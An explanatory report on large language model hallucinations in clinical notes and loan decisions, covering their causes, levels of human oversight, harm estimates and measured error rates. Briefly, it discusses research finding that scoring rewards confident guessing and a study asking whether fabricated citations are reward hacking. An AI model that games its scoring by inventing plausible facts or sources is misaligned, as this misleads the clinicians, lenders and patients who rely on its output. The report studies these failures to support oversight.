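# Hallucinated AI outputs in medical diagnosis and financial decisions, and the human supervision of delegated decisions

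## What is a hallucination, and what does it mean to delegate a decision?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft clinical notes, summarise patient records and read loan applications. They sometimes produce statements that are false or unsupported by their source material, worded as fluently and confidently as true ones. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. In medicine and finance, the harm a hallucination causes depends largely on what the output is used for and whether a person checks it first.

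Two hypothetical cases show the kind of error this report examines. A patient sees her doctor about a cough, and software that listens to the visit drafts the note. Under "Allergies" the draft lists penicillin, though neither the patient nor the doctor mentioned an allergy. The doctor signs the note, and months later a colleague treating the same patient for pneumonia avoids amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, because of the listed allergy. At a bank, a loan officer asks a similar system to summarise an application. The file holds three payslips, a bank statement and a tax return. The summary puts the applicant's annual income at $84,000, a figure that does not appear in any of these documents or match any sum of their entries.

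A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict which word or part of a word is likely to come next. It produces an answer by repeating that prediction. A hallucination is output that is false, or unsupported by the material the model was given, but presented as fact. A hallucination is major if, left uncorrected, it could change the diagnosis, the treatment or the financial decision, as the allergy and the income figure could.

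An omission is the opposite error, in which the model leaves out relevant information that the source contains. If the patient had also reported chest pain and the draft note had not mentioned it, that would be an omission. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, separates the two errors in the same way. The distinction matters because a reviewer can find a hallucination by tracing each statement back to the source, but has to read the source itself to find what the output left out.

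Some papers use the word differently. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines a medical hallucination as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content, including faulty reasoning and biased generalisations as well as invented facts. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) reviewed 21 sources and reported no consensus on the definition, or even on whether the term is appropriate. It warns that this disagreement makes studies hard to compare. The same caution applies to the range of 1.47% to 61.6% that *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, gives for reported hallucination rates in medical summarisation.

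Writers also disagree about the word "hallucination", since a language model perceives nothing and so cannot misperceive. Some prefer "confabulation". Kim and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms, but *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" only for arbitrary answers that change when someone repeats the question. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 for "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without concern for whether it is true.

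### Contradicting the source and being wrong about the world

The definition above combines two faults that can occur separately. Output is unfaithful when it doesn't agree with the material the model was given, and non-factual when it doesn't agree with the world. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) points out that unfaithful output can happen to be correct. If the loan applicant really does earn $84,000, the summary is true but still a hallucination, because the bank has no evidence for the figure and the summary would have sounded just as certain if the applicant earned half as much.

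Kim and colleagues give medical examples of each fault. When a patient's notes record a severe penicillin allergy and the model recommends amoxicillin, the output conflicts with its input. When a user asks about a drug that does not exist and the model recommends "Penmerol", the output is false about the world, but nothing in the input contradicts it. A reviewer can catch the amoxicillin error by reading the notes, but needs a drug reference or a pharmacist to catch the Penmerol error.

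Researchers often label these two kinds "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but papers define "extrinsic" differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the training data or external reality. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for hallucination, uses the term only for output inconsistent with the training data, so it does not count a statement that was correct when the model was trained but has since become outdated. This definition is reasonable for grading a model, but it suits a hospital less well than one that counts any false output, because presenting a withdrawn dosing guideline as current is just as dangerous as inventing one.

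### How a narrow classifier goes wrong

Much of the AI already used in medicine and finance is of another kind, the narrow classifier, which takes one sort of input and returns one of a few fixed answers. A scan reader for lung nodules takes a chest image and returns "nodule" or "no nodule", often with a score. If it flags a scan with no nodule, that is a false positive, and if it misses a nodule, that is a false negative. A fraud detector that blocks a genuine card payment has also produced a false positive.

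These errors can do serious harm, but their types are known in advance. The developer can run the scan reader on thousands of images with confirmed diagnoses and publish its rates of false positives and false negatives, and a radiologist reviewing a flagged image knows to check whether the finding is real. A generative language model composes new text, and any clause of that text can be wrong. The note-taking software added an allergy entry without being asked about allergies, and nothing warned the doctor reviewing the draft that this line, out of about thirty on the page, was the one to doubt.

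A single product can produce both misclassifications and hallucinations. If a bank restricts a language model to answering "approve" or "refuse", a wrong answer is an ordinary misclassification. If the model also writes out its reasons, those reasons can contain hallucinations even when the answer is right.

### Why language models hallucinate

Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attribute hallucinations to both how developers train language models and how they score them. *Nature* published a revised version of their work in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

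During training, a model learns spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns that recur throughout the text. But a private person's birthday follows no pattern, and if the text mentions it once or never, the model has little or nothing to distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Yet a date is what usually follows the words "was born on". In a demonstration from the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn.

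They turn this intuition into a theorem by way of the classifier. Take all plausible statements and divide them into a valid set *V* and an error set *E*. Now set up a yes-or-no test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier on this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement: count a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, and as an error otherwise. The theorem then links the rate at which the model generates errors to the rate at which it fails the test:

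error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The two subtracted terms are usually small. For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is small because there are far more wrong dates than right ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model assigns to the statements above the threshold with their actual total probability in the training distribution. The standard training objective pushes δ towards zero. So even if every sentence in the training text is true, when the training data provide no way to tell true statements from false ones, the misclassification rate approaches one half and the lower bound on the error rate approaches one.

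A corollary of this result is that, in a simplified setting of arbitrary facts, the hallucination rate after this first stage of training is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

A particular patient's allergies and a particular applicant's income are arbitrary facts of this kind, so a model without the record has no basis for an answer. But in both invented cases the model did have the record or the conversation. Such errors are closer to what Kalai and colleagues call poor models, meaning systems whose internal representation does not suit the task. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and got "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model processes text in fragments such as "EEP"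 and "SEE", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a later model that spells the word out before answering, gets it right. Better engineering may therefore fix errors that contradict a supplied source more readily than it fixes gaps in knowledge, though the theorem does not guarantee this.

After the first stage, developers train the model further to give useful and accurate answers, which reduces hallucinations. They also compare versions on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, an answer with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, and abstention (declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, when unsure) scores zero. A model therefore gets a higher average score by guessing, even when the guess is unlikely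 to be right. Of ten popular benchmarks that the group examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

The *Nature* version adds an experiment on 4,326 short factual questions, with four models that were at the frontier in late 2025. Kalai and colleagues applied a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and the system abstains if the two answers disagree. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut the share of correct answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But if each wrong answer loses a point, the safeguard raises the average score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the researchers stated the scoring rule inside each question, the safeguard helped all four models at every penalty they tried. At penalties of three and nine points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have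 done better by never answering.

The experiment shows that ordinary scoring favours guessing. It does not establish that scoring caused the models' hallucinations, and others have disputed that claim. *Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) argues that the cause is the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. According to the paper, a transformer tracks which words go together, has no representation of which information it has or lacks, and must always produce a continuation. If so, changing the incentives would change the style of the output without removing the cause, and only an external check against verified facts could stop false answers.

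Their argument rests largely on their own earlier papers, and its strongest claim is hard to reconcile with other evidence. A model can produce "I don't know" as a continuation, and in the *Nature* experiment the models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites findings that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. It also describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable, giving as a counterexample a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, which would seem to include "I don't know", whereas Kalai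 and colleagues treat that response as valid. Nobody in this dispute has shown that a general-purpose model can answer a wide range of questions usefully and never hallucinate.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the incentive account more directly by putting 900 questions on law, science and medicine to open models at successive stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before the later training stages to 56.7% after them. Asking for sources greatly increased fabrication in the later-stage models but not in the original early-stage ones. This fits the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported. But fabrication did not concentrate where the theory had predicted, and Naboulsi concedes that models simply following the request for citations could explain the same pattern. Naboulsi's verdict on reward as the cause is "possibly,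 but not proven". The study is a single-author preprint on mid-sized open models, so it provides little evidence about the largest commercial ones.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting it make part or all of a decision that a person would otherwise make. Most uses in medicine and finance fall into four degrees of delegation.

| Degree | In a clinic | At a lender |
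|---|---|---|
| The AI informs | It summarises the record, and the doctor decides on treatment | It summarises the file, and the officer judges the application |
| The AI recommends | It proposes a drug and dose, and the doctor chooses | It proposes approval or refusal, and the officer chooses |
| The AI decides, subject to approval | It prepares the prescription, which waits for the doctor's approval | It sets the outcome and terms, which wait for the officer's approval |
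| The AI decides and acts | It renews the prescription | It grants the loan and releases the money |

The middle rows are easy to confuse. A doctor who receives a recommendation still has to make a choice, but one who receives a finished prescription only has to approve it, and the AI's choice stands unless the doctor objects.

Scales like this one are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. A recent version, Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) shows that the scales are inconsistent. It includes one in which the "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when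 a person calls on it, whereas Feng and colleagues use the term for a human user while the AI leads the work. A vendor's claim that a product is at "level 3" therefore means little unless the buyer knows which scale the vendor is using.

Human supervision means that a person checks, approves, corrects or stops what an AI system does. Laws usually call it human oversight. It takes one of two forms. In case-by-case review, a person checks each output before it takes effect, as the doctor is supposed to do before signing the note. In monitoring, outputs take effect at once and a person watches samples, totals or alarms. For example, a lender might let the system grant small loans and have an officer read one file in fifty each week. The officer may well notice that income figures have started to differ from the payslips, but by then the bank has already paid out on the other forty-nine.

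Many real arrangements mix the two. When a person has Feng and colleagues' approver role, for example, the system acts alone until it fails or reaches an action that someone has marked as consequential, and then asks for consent. Whoever marks those actions decides which hallucinations a person has a chance to see in time. In their observer role, a person can read activity logs but can intervene only with an emergency off switch.

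Case-by-case review is in principle the stronger safeguard, because a person can catch an error before it takes effect, but it works only if that person really checks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" among the unsolved problems of the approver role. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, is a reason to take this problem seriously. If loan officers approve every file without opening it, the system in practice decides and acts on its own, even though its decisions are subject to approval under the bank's procedures.

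## How does the harm depend on where the output enters the decision?

The harm from a hallucination depends on what happens to the output. A false penicillin allergy in an AI-drafted note does no harm if the doctor deletes it, but if she signs the note with the error still in it, the entry can change a prescription months later.

For a batch of outputs, the expected harm is roughly the product of six quantities:

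expected harm = number of outputs × hallucination rate × share that could change the decision × share not caught × share acted on × cost of the wrong action

An example with invented figures shows how the factors multiply. A lender's system summarises 10,000 loan applications a year and gives a false income in 2% of them, or 200 files. In 20 of those files, the false figure would turn a refusal into an approval. Loan officers catch half of the 20. Of the remaining ten applicants, two borrow elsewhere, so the lender makes eight loans it should have refused. If each bad loan loses $5,000 on average, the expected loss is $40,000 a year. If the lender then lets the system approve loans without review, the loss doubles to $80,000, although the model is as accurate as before.

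The number of outputs tends to grow as people review less, because reviewers' time no longer limits how many files the system can handle. The hallucination rate depends mostly on the model and the task, and it must use the same unit as the count of outputs, so a rate per sentence needs a count of sentences. The share that could change the decision is the proportion of hallucinations that are major. The share not caught is one minus the catch rate. The share acted on excludes errors that get past review but have no effect, such as a prescription that the patient never collects. The harm may be financial loss, injury or delay, and it often falls on someone other than the organisation using the AI.

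Where the output enters the decision mainly affects the share of errors not caught, the share acted on and the severity of the harm. It can also affect the other factors, as some of the evidence below shows.

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* reports how often hallucinations got past a filter and affected a diagnosis. In simulated patient cases, an AI agent called OpenManus produced 728 hallucinations (invented patient statements or test results), about 3.4 per case. A second model, acting as a filter, blocked 532 of them (73%). The remaining 196 affected the diagnosis in 149 cases, about 70% of all cases. A filter that stops nearly three in four errors can therefore leave most cases affected if each case contains several errors. A modified version of the agent produced 461 hallucinations, and the share of cases affected fell to 36%.

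### Which errors change the decision

Lenders often compare an applicant's monthly debt payments with her monthly income. Suppose an applicant pays $2,000 a month towards her debts, and the lender's limit is 36% of income. If she earns $5,000, the ratio is 40% and the lender should refuse. If the AI summary wrongly gives her income as $6,000, the ratio falls to 33% and the application passes. For an applicant with the same debts who earns $8,000, the same $1,000 error moves the ratio from 25% to 22%, and the lender approves either way.

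The cutoff is an income of about $5,556 (2,000 ÷ 0.36). A false income changes this decision only if it and the true income are on opposite sides of the cutoff. The share of hallucinations that are major therefore depends on the applicants as well as the model. A lender whose customers' incomes cluster near the cutoff will see more reversed decisions than one whose customers mostly earn well above it.

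Errors in the other direction are harder to see. If the summary gives an income of $6,000 as $5,000, the lender refuses someone who qualifies. Missed payments eventually reveal a bad approval, but a wrongly refused applicant has no repayment record that could reveal the mistake.

### When the factors move together

Multiplying averages gives the correct expected loss only if the factors are unrelated, and often they aren't. Suppose that, of 20 false approvals, ten would cost the lender $1,000 each and ten would cost $9,000 each, for an average of $5,000. If officers catch half of them at random, the expected loss is $50,000. If they catch the ten $1,000 approvals and miss the ten $9,000 ones, the catch rate is still 50% but the loss is $90,000. Officers who look harder at large loans would lower the loss instead.

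Some evidence suggests that plausible errors are the hardest to catch. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted false figures in financial analyses and had language models look for them without access to the source documents. The models detected 71% to 98% of altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of altered dollar amounts. Many of the altered percentages were obviously wrong, whereas a company's stated costs can be 13% too high and still look normal for its industry.

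The hallucination rate can also depend on the task the user sets. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four recent models correlations too weak to establish cause and effect. The models withheld a causal judgement in 92% to 100% of trials when prompted for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when prompted for practical advice about the same statistics. After a short follow-up request to reconsider the causal relationships, they became cautious again in 71% to 100% of cases, so they were able to recognise the problem.

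Okumura's scenarios concerned companies adopting AI, not patients or borrowers, and unjustified causal claims are only one kind of unsupported statement. Still, the result suggests that an error rate measured on summaries may not hold when the same model gives recommendations.

### From the record to the action

An AI output can enter a decision as part of the record, as a summary, as a recommendation, as the decision itself or as an action. Records and summaries both inform the person who decides, but they differ in how long they last and who reads them.

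Some AI outputs enter the record that later decisions draw on. AI scribes listen to a consultation and write the note, and *Beyond human ears* describes scribes documenting examinations that never took place. In finance, software that writes up a bank's phone calls might record that a customer has no other debts when she said nothing about them. Nobody is deciding anything yet, so the false entry does no immediate harm and a busy reviewer has little reason to examine it closely. The people who later rely on it were usually not part of the conversation.

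A summary condenses the record for someone about to make a decision. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patient charts. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when the chart said "moderate". That difference directly affects whether to consider replacing the valve. The loan summary that stated an unsupported income of $84,000 is a similar case in finance. The reader could still check either summary against its source, but people use summaries to avoid reading the source.

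Most errors in summaries may be less serious than these. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 emergency visits, errors had a low potential for harm on average. But a low average can include a few dangerous errors, which may account for most of the expected harm.

A recommendation proposes what to do. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 responses from a system that advises clinicians in African primary care, and evaluators found hallucinated content in 50 of them (3.4%). In one, the system read "FGC" in a patient's note as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". In another, it flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A financial adviser's software might similarly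 recommend a fund to a retired client by citing a capital guarantee that isn't in the fund's documents.

The clinician or adviser can reject the recommendation, but the order of events affects how likely they are to do so. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first.

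When the AI makes the decision and a person only approves it, the AI might prepare a repeat prescription with a dose that appears nowhere in the patient's record, for a doctor to approve. A lender's system might use the false $84,000 income to set the size and interest rate of a loan. The approval screen may show only the loan terms and not the income used to set them.

At the action stage, the system sends the prescription to the pharmacy or transfers the money itself. Nobody reviews the output before it takes effect, so only an automatic check can stop an error beforehand. Monitoring can still limit the damage and prevent repeats. The number of outputs also matters more at this stage, because the same fault can affect hundreds of files before anyone notices a pattern.

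An output that enters the decision later doesn't always do more harm. An automatic reminder for an appointment that doesn't exist wastes someone's morning, while a false allergy in a patient's record can affect treatment for years.

### Errors in the record: a study of 450 clinical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured the hallucination rate in clinical notes and the share of hallucinations that are major, which are two of the formula's factors. They had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, in 18 experiments of 25 notes each. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript and every sentence of the transcript with the note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors also marked which errors were major.

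Hallucinations appeared in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the 450 notes (1.47%), and 84 of the 191 (44%) were major. Notes averaged about 29 sentences, so there were about 42 hallucinations per 100 notes.

The most common type was fabrication, with 82 cases. Another 56 were negations of something clinically relevant, which often contradicted what the doctor or patient had said. The remaining 53 mixed up unrelated topics or gave a cause that nobody had stated. Major hallucinations appeared most often in the Plan section (21%), which sets out treatment, tests and follow-up. This is a concern because colleagues and patients may act directly on the plan.

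Omissions were more common than hallucinations. The notes left out 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) that should have been reflected in them, and 286 of these omissions (16.7%) were major. There were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, although Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. A hospital that checked only for invented content would therefore miss most of the major errors.

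Revising the prompt, the written instructions given to the model, changed these counts considerably. Between Experiments 3 and 8, the team revised the template and added style rules, such as recording important negative findings and marking missing information as "unknown". Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. In a separate series that produced structured output for electronic records, revised instructions cut major omissions from 61 to 0, but total hallucinations fell only from 4 to 3.

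Some changes made the notes worse. In Experiment 5, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Compared with Experiment 3, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25, out of 84 in the whole study, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47.

The 1.47% is therefore an average over good and bad designs and doesn't describe any single product. In one of the 18 experiments, clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and another tested whether the model could repair a deliberately flawed note. The study used mock consultations and a model from 2023. The researchers also compared prompts on the same transcripts, which tends to make the prompts they chose look better than they are.

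Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best prompts produce fewer errors than human note-takers, citing earlier work that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. In their own comparison, however, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which sells AI note-taking software, and the baseline prompts came from its product. The study's detailed reporting of failed experiments counts in its favour, but its claim that the prompts outperform human note-takers needs independent confirmation.

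The team also graded major hallucinations by the likelihood of an error and the severity of its consequences, using a risk grid adapted from medical-device safety. These two factors correspond to the hallucination rate and the cost in the harm formula. The grid omits the catch rate because it covers what could happen if nobody corrects the error.

The number of hallucinations left in the notes depends heavily on review. The 84 major hallucinations in 450 notes amount to about 187 per 1,000. The table shows how many would remain if reviewers caught 90%, 50% or 16% of them. The 16% rate comes from one study of human review.

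| Source of the rate | Major hallucinations per 1,000 notes | Left at a 90% catch rate | Left at 50% | Left at 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 experiments | 187 | 19 | 93 | 157 |
| All except Experiment 5 | 139 | 14 | 69 | 117 |
| Experiment 8 alone | 40 | 4 | 20 | 34 |

On these figures, the Experiment 8 prompt with a mediocre reviewer leaves about as many errors (20) as the pooled rate with an excellent reviewer (19). But the figure of 40 per 1,000 comes from a single hallucination in 25 notes, which by ordinary statistics is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one note in 1,000 to one in five.

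In a smaller study at a working hospital in Kyoto, *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, Nakano and Imura (2026) applied the same definitions to 11 AI-drafted discharge summaries. They found one omission and 19 hallucinations, ten of them major. That is about 1.7 hallucinations per document, compared with 0.4 in the GPT-4 notes, though a similar share were major (53% compared with 44%).

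Nakano and Imura warn against comparing the numbers directly because the language, document type and software all differed. The input also differed, which may explain some of the gap. GPT-4 worked from a single conversation, while the Japanese system used records accumulated over a hospital stay. Twelve of the 19 hallucinations were contextual errors, typically an old assessment result that the draft gave as the patient's current state. These results were correct when a therapist first entered them, so a reviewer who only checked that they appeared somewhere in the record would have missed the error.

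The two researchers rated the drafts before the responsible therapists had corrected them. The hospital required therapists to check every draft, but the study didn't measure how many errors they caught. So neither study shows how many major hallucinations would reach a patient's final record.

### Reversibility and the time left to notice

The harm from a wrong action depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. Correcting a draft takes seconds. A bank can reopen an application it wrongly refused, but by then the applicant may have lost the house she wanted to buy. The bank may never recover money that a fraudulent borrower has moved abroad, and a patient who has swallowed the wrong dose can't undo it.

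The time between the output and its effect also matters. A longer delay gives people more chances to find the error, but the evidence they need may disappear in the meantime. A doctor who signs a note the same afternoon can probably remember that nobody mentioned penicillin. Six months later she probably can't, and the clinic may have deleted the recording. An error can therefore be hard to correct even when the record is easy to change, because nobody can tell that the entry is wrong.

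Smith and Judeh (2026) apply similar reasoning to American hospitals in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*. They propose a review after staff assign billing codes but before the hospital submits its claim to the insurer. At that point a reviewer can see the combined effect of several AI tools on one patient's record, can often still recover the source material, and has time to fix the record.

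The review would come too late for an output that affects immediate treatment, so Smith and Judeh prefer a check at the point of care in those cases. They consider audits after billing useful for spotting patterns, but individual records may be hard to correct by then. They argue for their proposal but report no trial results, and the lead author works for a documentation company.

### How a false entry spreads

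Once a false entry is in the record, people and software can copy it. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that after a doctor signs a note, another clinician may read it, a later note may repeat it, and referrals, orders, billing codes and other AI tools may draw on it. A wrong dose can pass into the next medication list. Omissions can spread too. If the note leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next doctor doesn't know she reported it. Their letter contains no new data, but they ask researchers to track errors after the note is signed instead of grading only the first draft.

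Copying was widespread in medical records long before AI scribes. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation.

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, studied how such copying affects accuracy in one American intensive care unit. The share of copied text in the notes of resident doctors (doctors in specialist training) rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer checked the copied text in 173 notes against test results, medication records and orders, and found 521 errors in 149 of them. Most of the errors were in the assessment and plan. Notes with more copied text also had more outdated statements, which were the main fault in the Japanese discharge summaries too.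 These were human errors, but AI-written errors would be subject to the same copying.

AI scribes can also pass on mistakes people made earlier. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged consultations in English and Spanish in which an interpreter made 20 scripted errors. One commercial scribe carried 11 of them into the note and another carried 12. In one scene the patient said she did not hear well and had ringing in one ear, but the interpreter left out the hearing loss. One scribe wrote that she had "no other hearing problems", turning the interpreter's omission into a false statement.

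An error that is minor for one decision can become major for another when the output is copied. The applicant who earns $8,000 a month was recorded as earning $9,000, which made no difference to her original loan. Suppose the bank keeps that figure and she later applies for a loan that would raise her debt payments to $3,000 a month. Those payments would be 33% of her recorded income but 37.5% of her real income, so the bank would approve a loan that its own rule should have stopped. Correcting the original summary won't help if other systems have already copied the figure.

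### How errors accumulate along a chain

AI systems increasingly carry out several steps in a row, each using the result of the one before. A loan system might extract the applicant's income, add up the debts, calculate the ratio of debt to income, compare it with the lender's policy and write the recommendation. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten such steps, all are right about 60% of the time.

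The steps in a real chain aren't equally difficult. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning puzzles, found that errors concentrated on a few hard steps. Suppose four of the loan system's steps never fail and the remaining one, reading a poorly scanned payslip, is right 75% of the time. The average accuracy per step is still 95%, and the chain is right 75% of the time, close to the earlier figure. But the lender can find every error by checking only the payslip reading.

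Errors aren't independent either. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model's earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely. Its analysis of failed runs on three standard tests of AI agents found a similar pattern in roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of them, though the classification involved some subjective judgement. If each step is 95% accurate when all earlier steps were right, self-conditioning doesn't change the 77% of runs that have no errors, but it makes the other 23% worse because one error is likely to lead to more.

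According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), agents often patch problems locally instead of rechecking their early assumptions. The final output can then be internally consistent but wrong, which makes the original error hard to locate.

But later steps sometimes repair earlier errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the usual compounding calculation is accurate only if errors at different steps are independent, and cites evidence that error rates can fall at certain points in a sequence. So the chance that the final answer is right may be higher than 77%, which is the chance that no step goes wrong.

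Two experiments on chains of AI agents gave conflicting results. Singh and Pawar built a four-step chain for financial analysis, in which a researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated ratios, a writer turned them into prose and a reviewer checked the text for consistency. They altered 346 figures after the research step. In their example, Boeing's cost of goods sold becomes $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the false figure, the writer attributes the increase to supply-chain problems, and the reviewer approves the result. Without the source documents, GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the false figures after the research step but only 50.9% in the final report.

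In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed general-knowledge answers through up to three models and scored each version for hallucination from 0 (none) to 1. As answers moved along the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later models seem to have removed some true content along with the false. A language model did part of the scoring, so the exact values are less certain.

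The results probably differed because the later steps had different information available. Each model in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and on general topics it could draw on its own training. In the financial chain, each agent saw only the previous agent's text, which gave it no way to find the true figure. The interpreter study fits this explanation. When the interpreter changed a painkiller schedule from every six hours to every four, both scribes recorded six, presumably because the doctor's original English was on the recording. Likewise, a later step in a loan system could correct a false income only if it had access to the payslips.

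Singh and Pawar also tested where to put the checks. With no checking, 60.7% of the false figures survived into the final report. A program that compared the numbers with reference figures left 58.4% when it ran only at the end of the chain and 16.2% when it ran after every step. The check right after the research step caught 75.4% of the false figures before later steps used them.

The comparison makes checking at the end look weaker than it is, because the end check could flag an error but not correct it. A bank employee who received a flagged report could send it back. Early checking also had drawbacks. In about a third of the cases where the program caught a false figure, the next agent failed to insert the right one and left a gap, and the reports scored lower for quality (3.93 out of 5, against 4.44). However, a lender can notice a missing income figure much more easily than a false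 one.

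## How often do models hallucinate in clinical work?

Published hallucination rates for clinical work range from about 1% to more than 80%. Some of this variation comes from real differences between models and tasks, but much of it comes from how researchers count hallucinations. To interpret a rate, a reader needs to know what it is a percentage of, what counted as a hallucination, whether the researchers planted an error in the input, and how old the model was.

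Hallucination rates look much higher when researchers count by document instead of by sentence. Asgari and colleagues' 1.47% is a rate per sentence. If the errors fell at random, about 35% of their 29-sentence notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁹). Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* describes a pilot study that counted by document. GPT-4o and Llama-3 each wrote summaries of about 500 words for 50 detailed medical notes. GPT-4o gave incorrect information in 21 summaries (42%) and Llama-3 in 19 (38%). A 500-word summary has perhaps 25 sentences, so one false sentence in every 50 would produce rates of about that size.

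The rate depends just as much on how hallucination is defined. TechTarget describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital physicians received nightly draft summaries of their patients' stays from a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the most common problem was missing information (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%), while made-up content was rare (2%). Counting only made-up content gives a defensible hallucination rate of 2%. Including factual mistakes that contradict the record, since they are also unsupported by their source, could raise the rate to as much as 22%.

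In tests with planted errors, researchers put a false detail into the input and count how often the model treats it as true. The result is the chance of an error when the input already contains one, not the error rate across all inputs. Suppose 2% of referral letters mention a lab test that does not exist, and a model summarizing those letters treats the test as real 65% of the time. The error would then appear in 1.3% of all its summaries.

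Finally, published results lag behind model releases. Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues' *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* appeared in January 2026, but the team had used the models between December 2024 and March 2025. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published clinical hallucination rate for any model released since mid-2026. The newest models whose results are reported below date from late 2025.

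### Diagnostic questions and reasoning

Kim and colleagues first released *Medical Hallucinations In Foundation Models And Their Impact On Healthcare* in March 2025 and have since revised it. The current abstract covers seven general-purpose models and four specialised for medicine, tested on seven tasks that involve medical reasoning or finding biomedical information. The general-purpose models gave a significantly higher proportion of answers free of hallucinations, so a hospital can't assume that a model sold as "medical" is safer.

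The revision also narrowed the definition to output that is incorrect, illogical or unsupported by clinical evidence "in ways that could alter clinical decisions", which is close to what this field would call a major hallucination. A rate based on that definition should be lower than one that counts every false statement.

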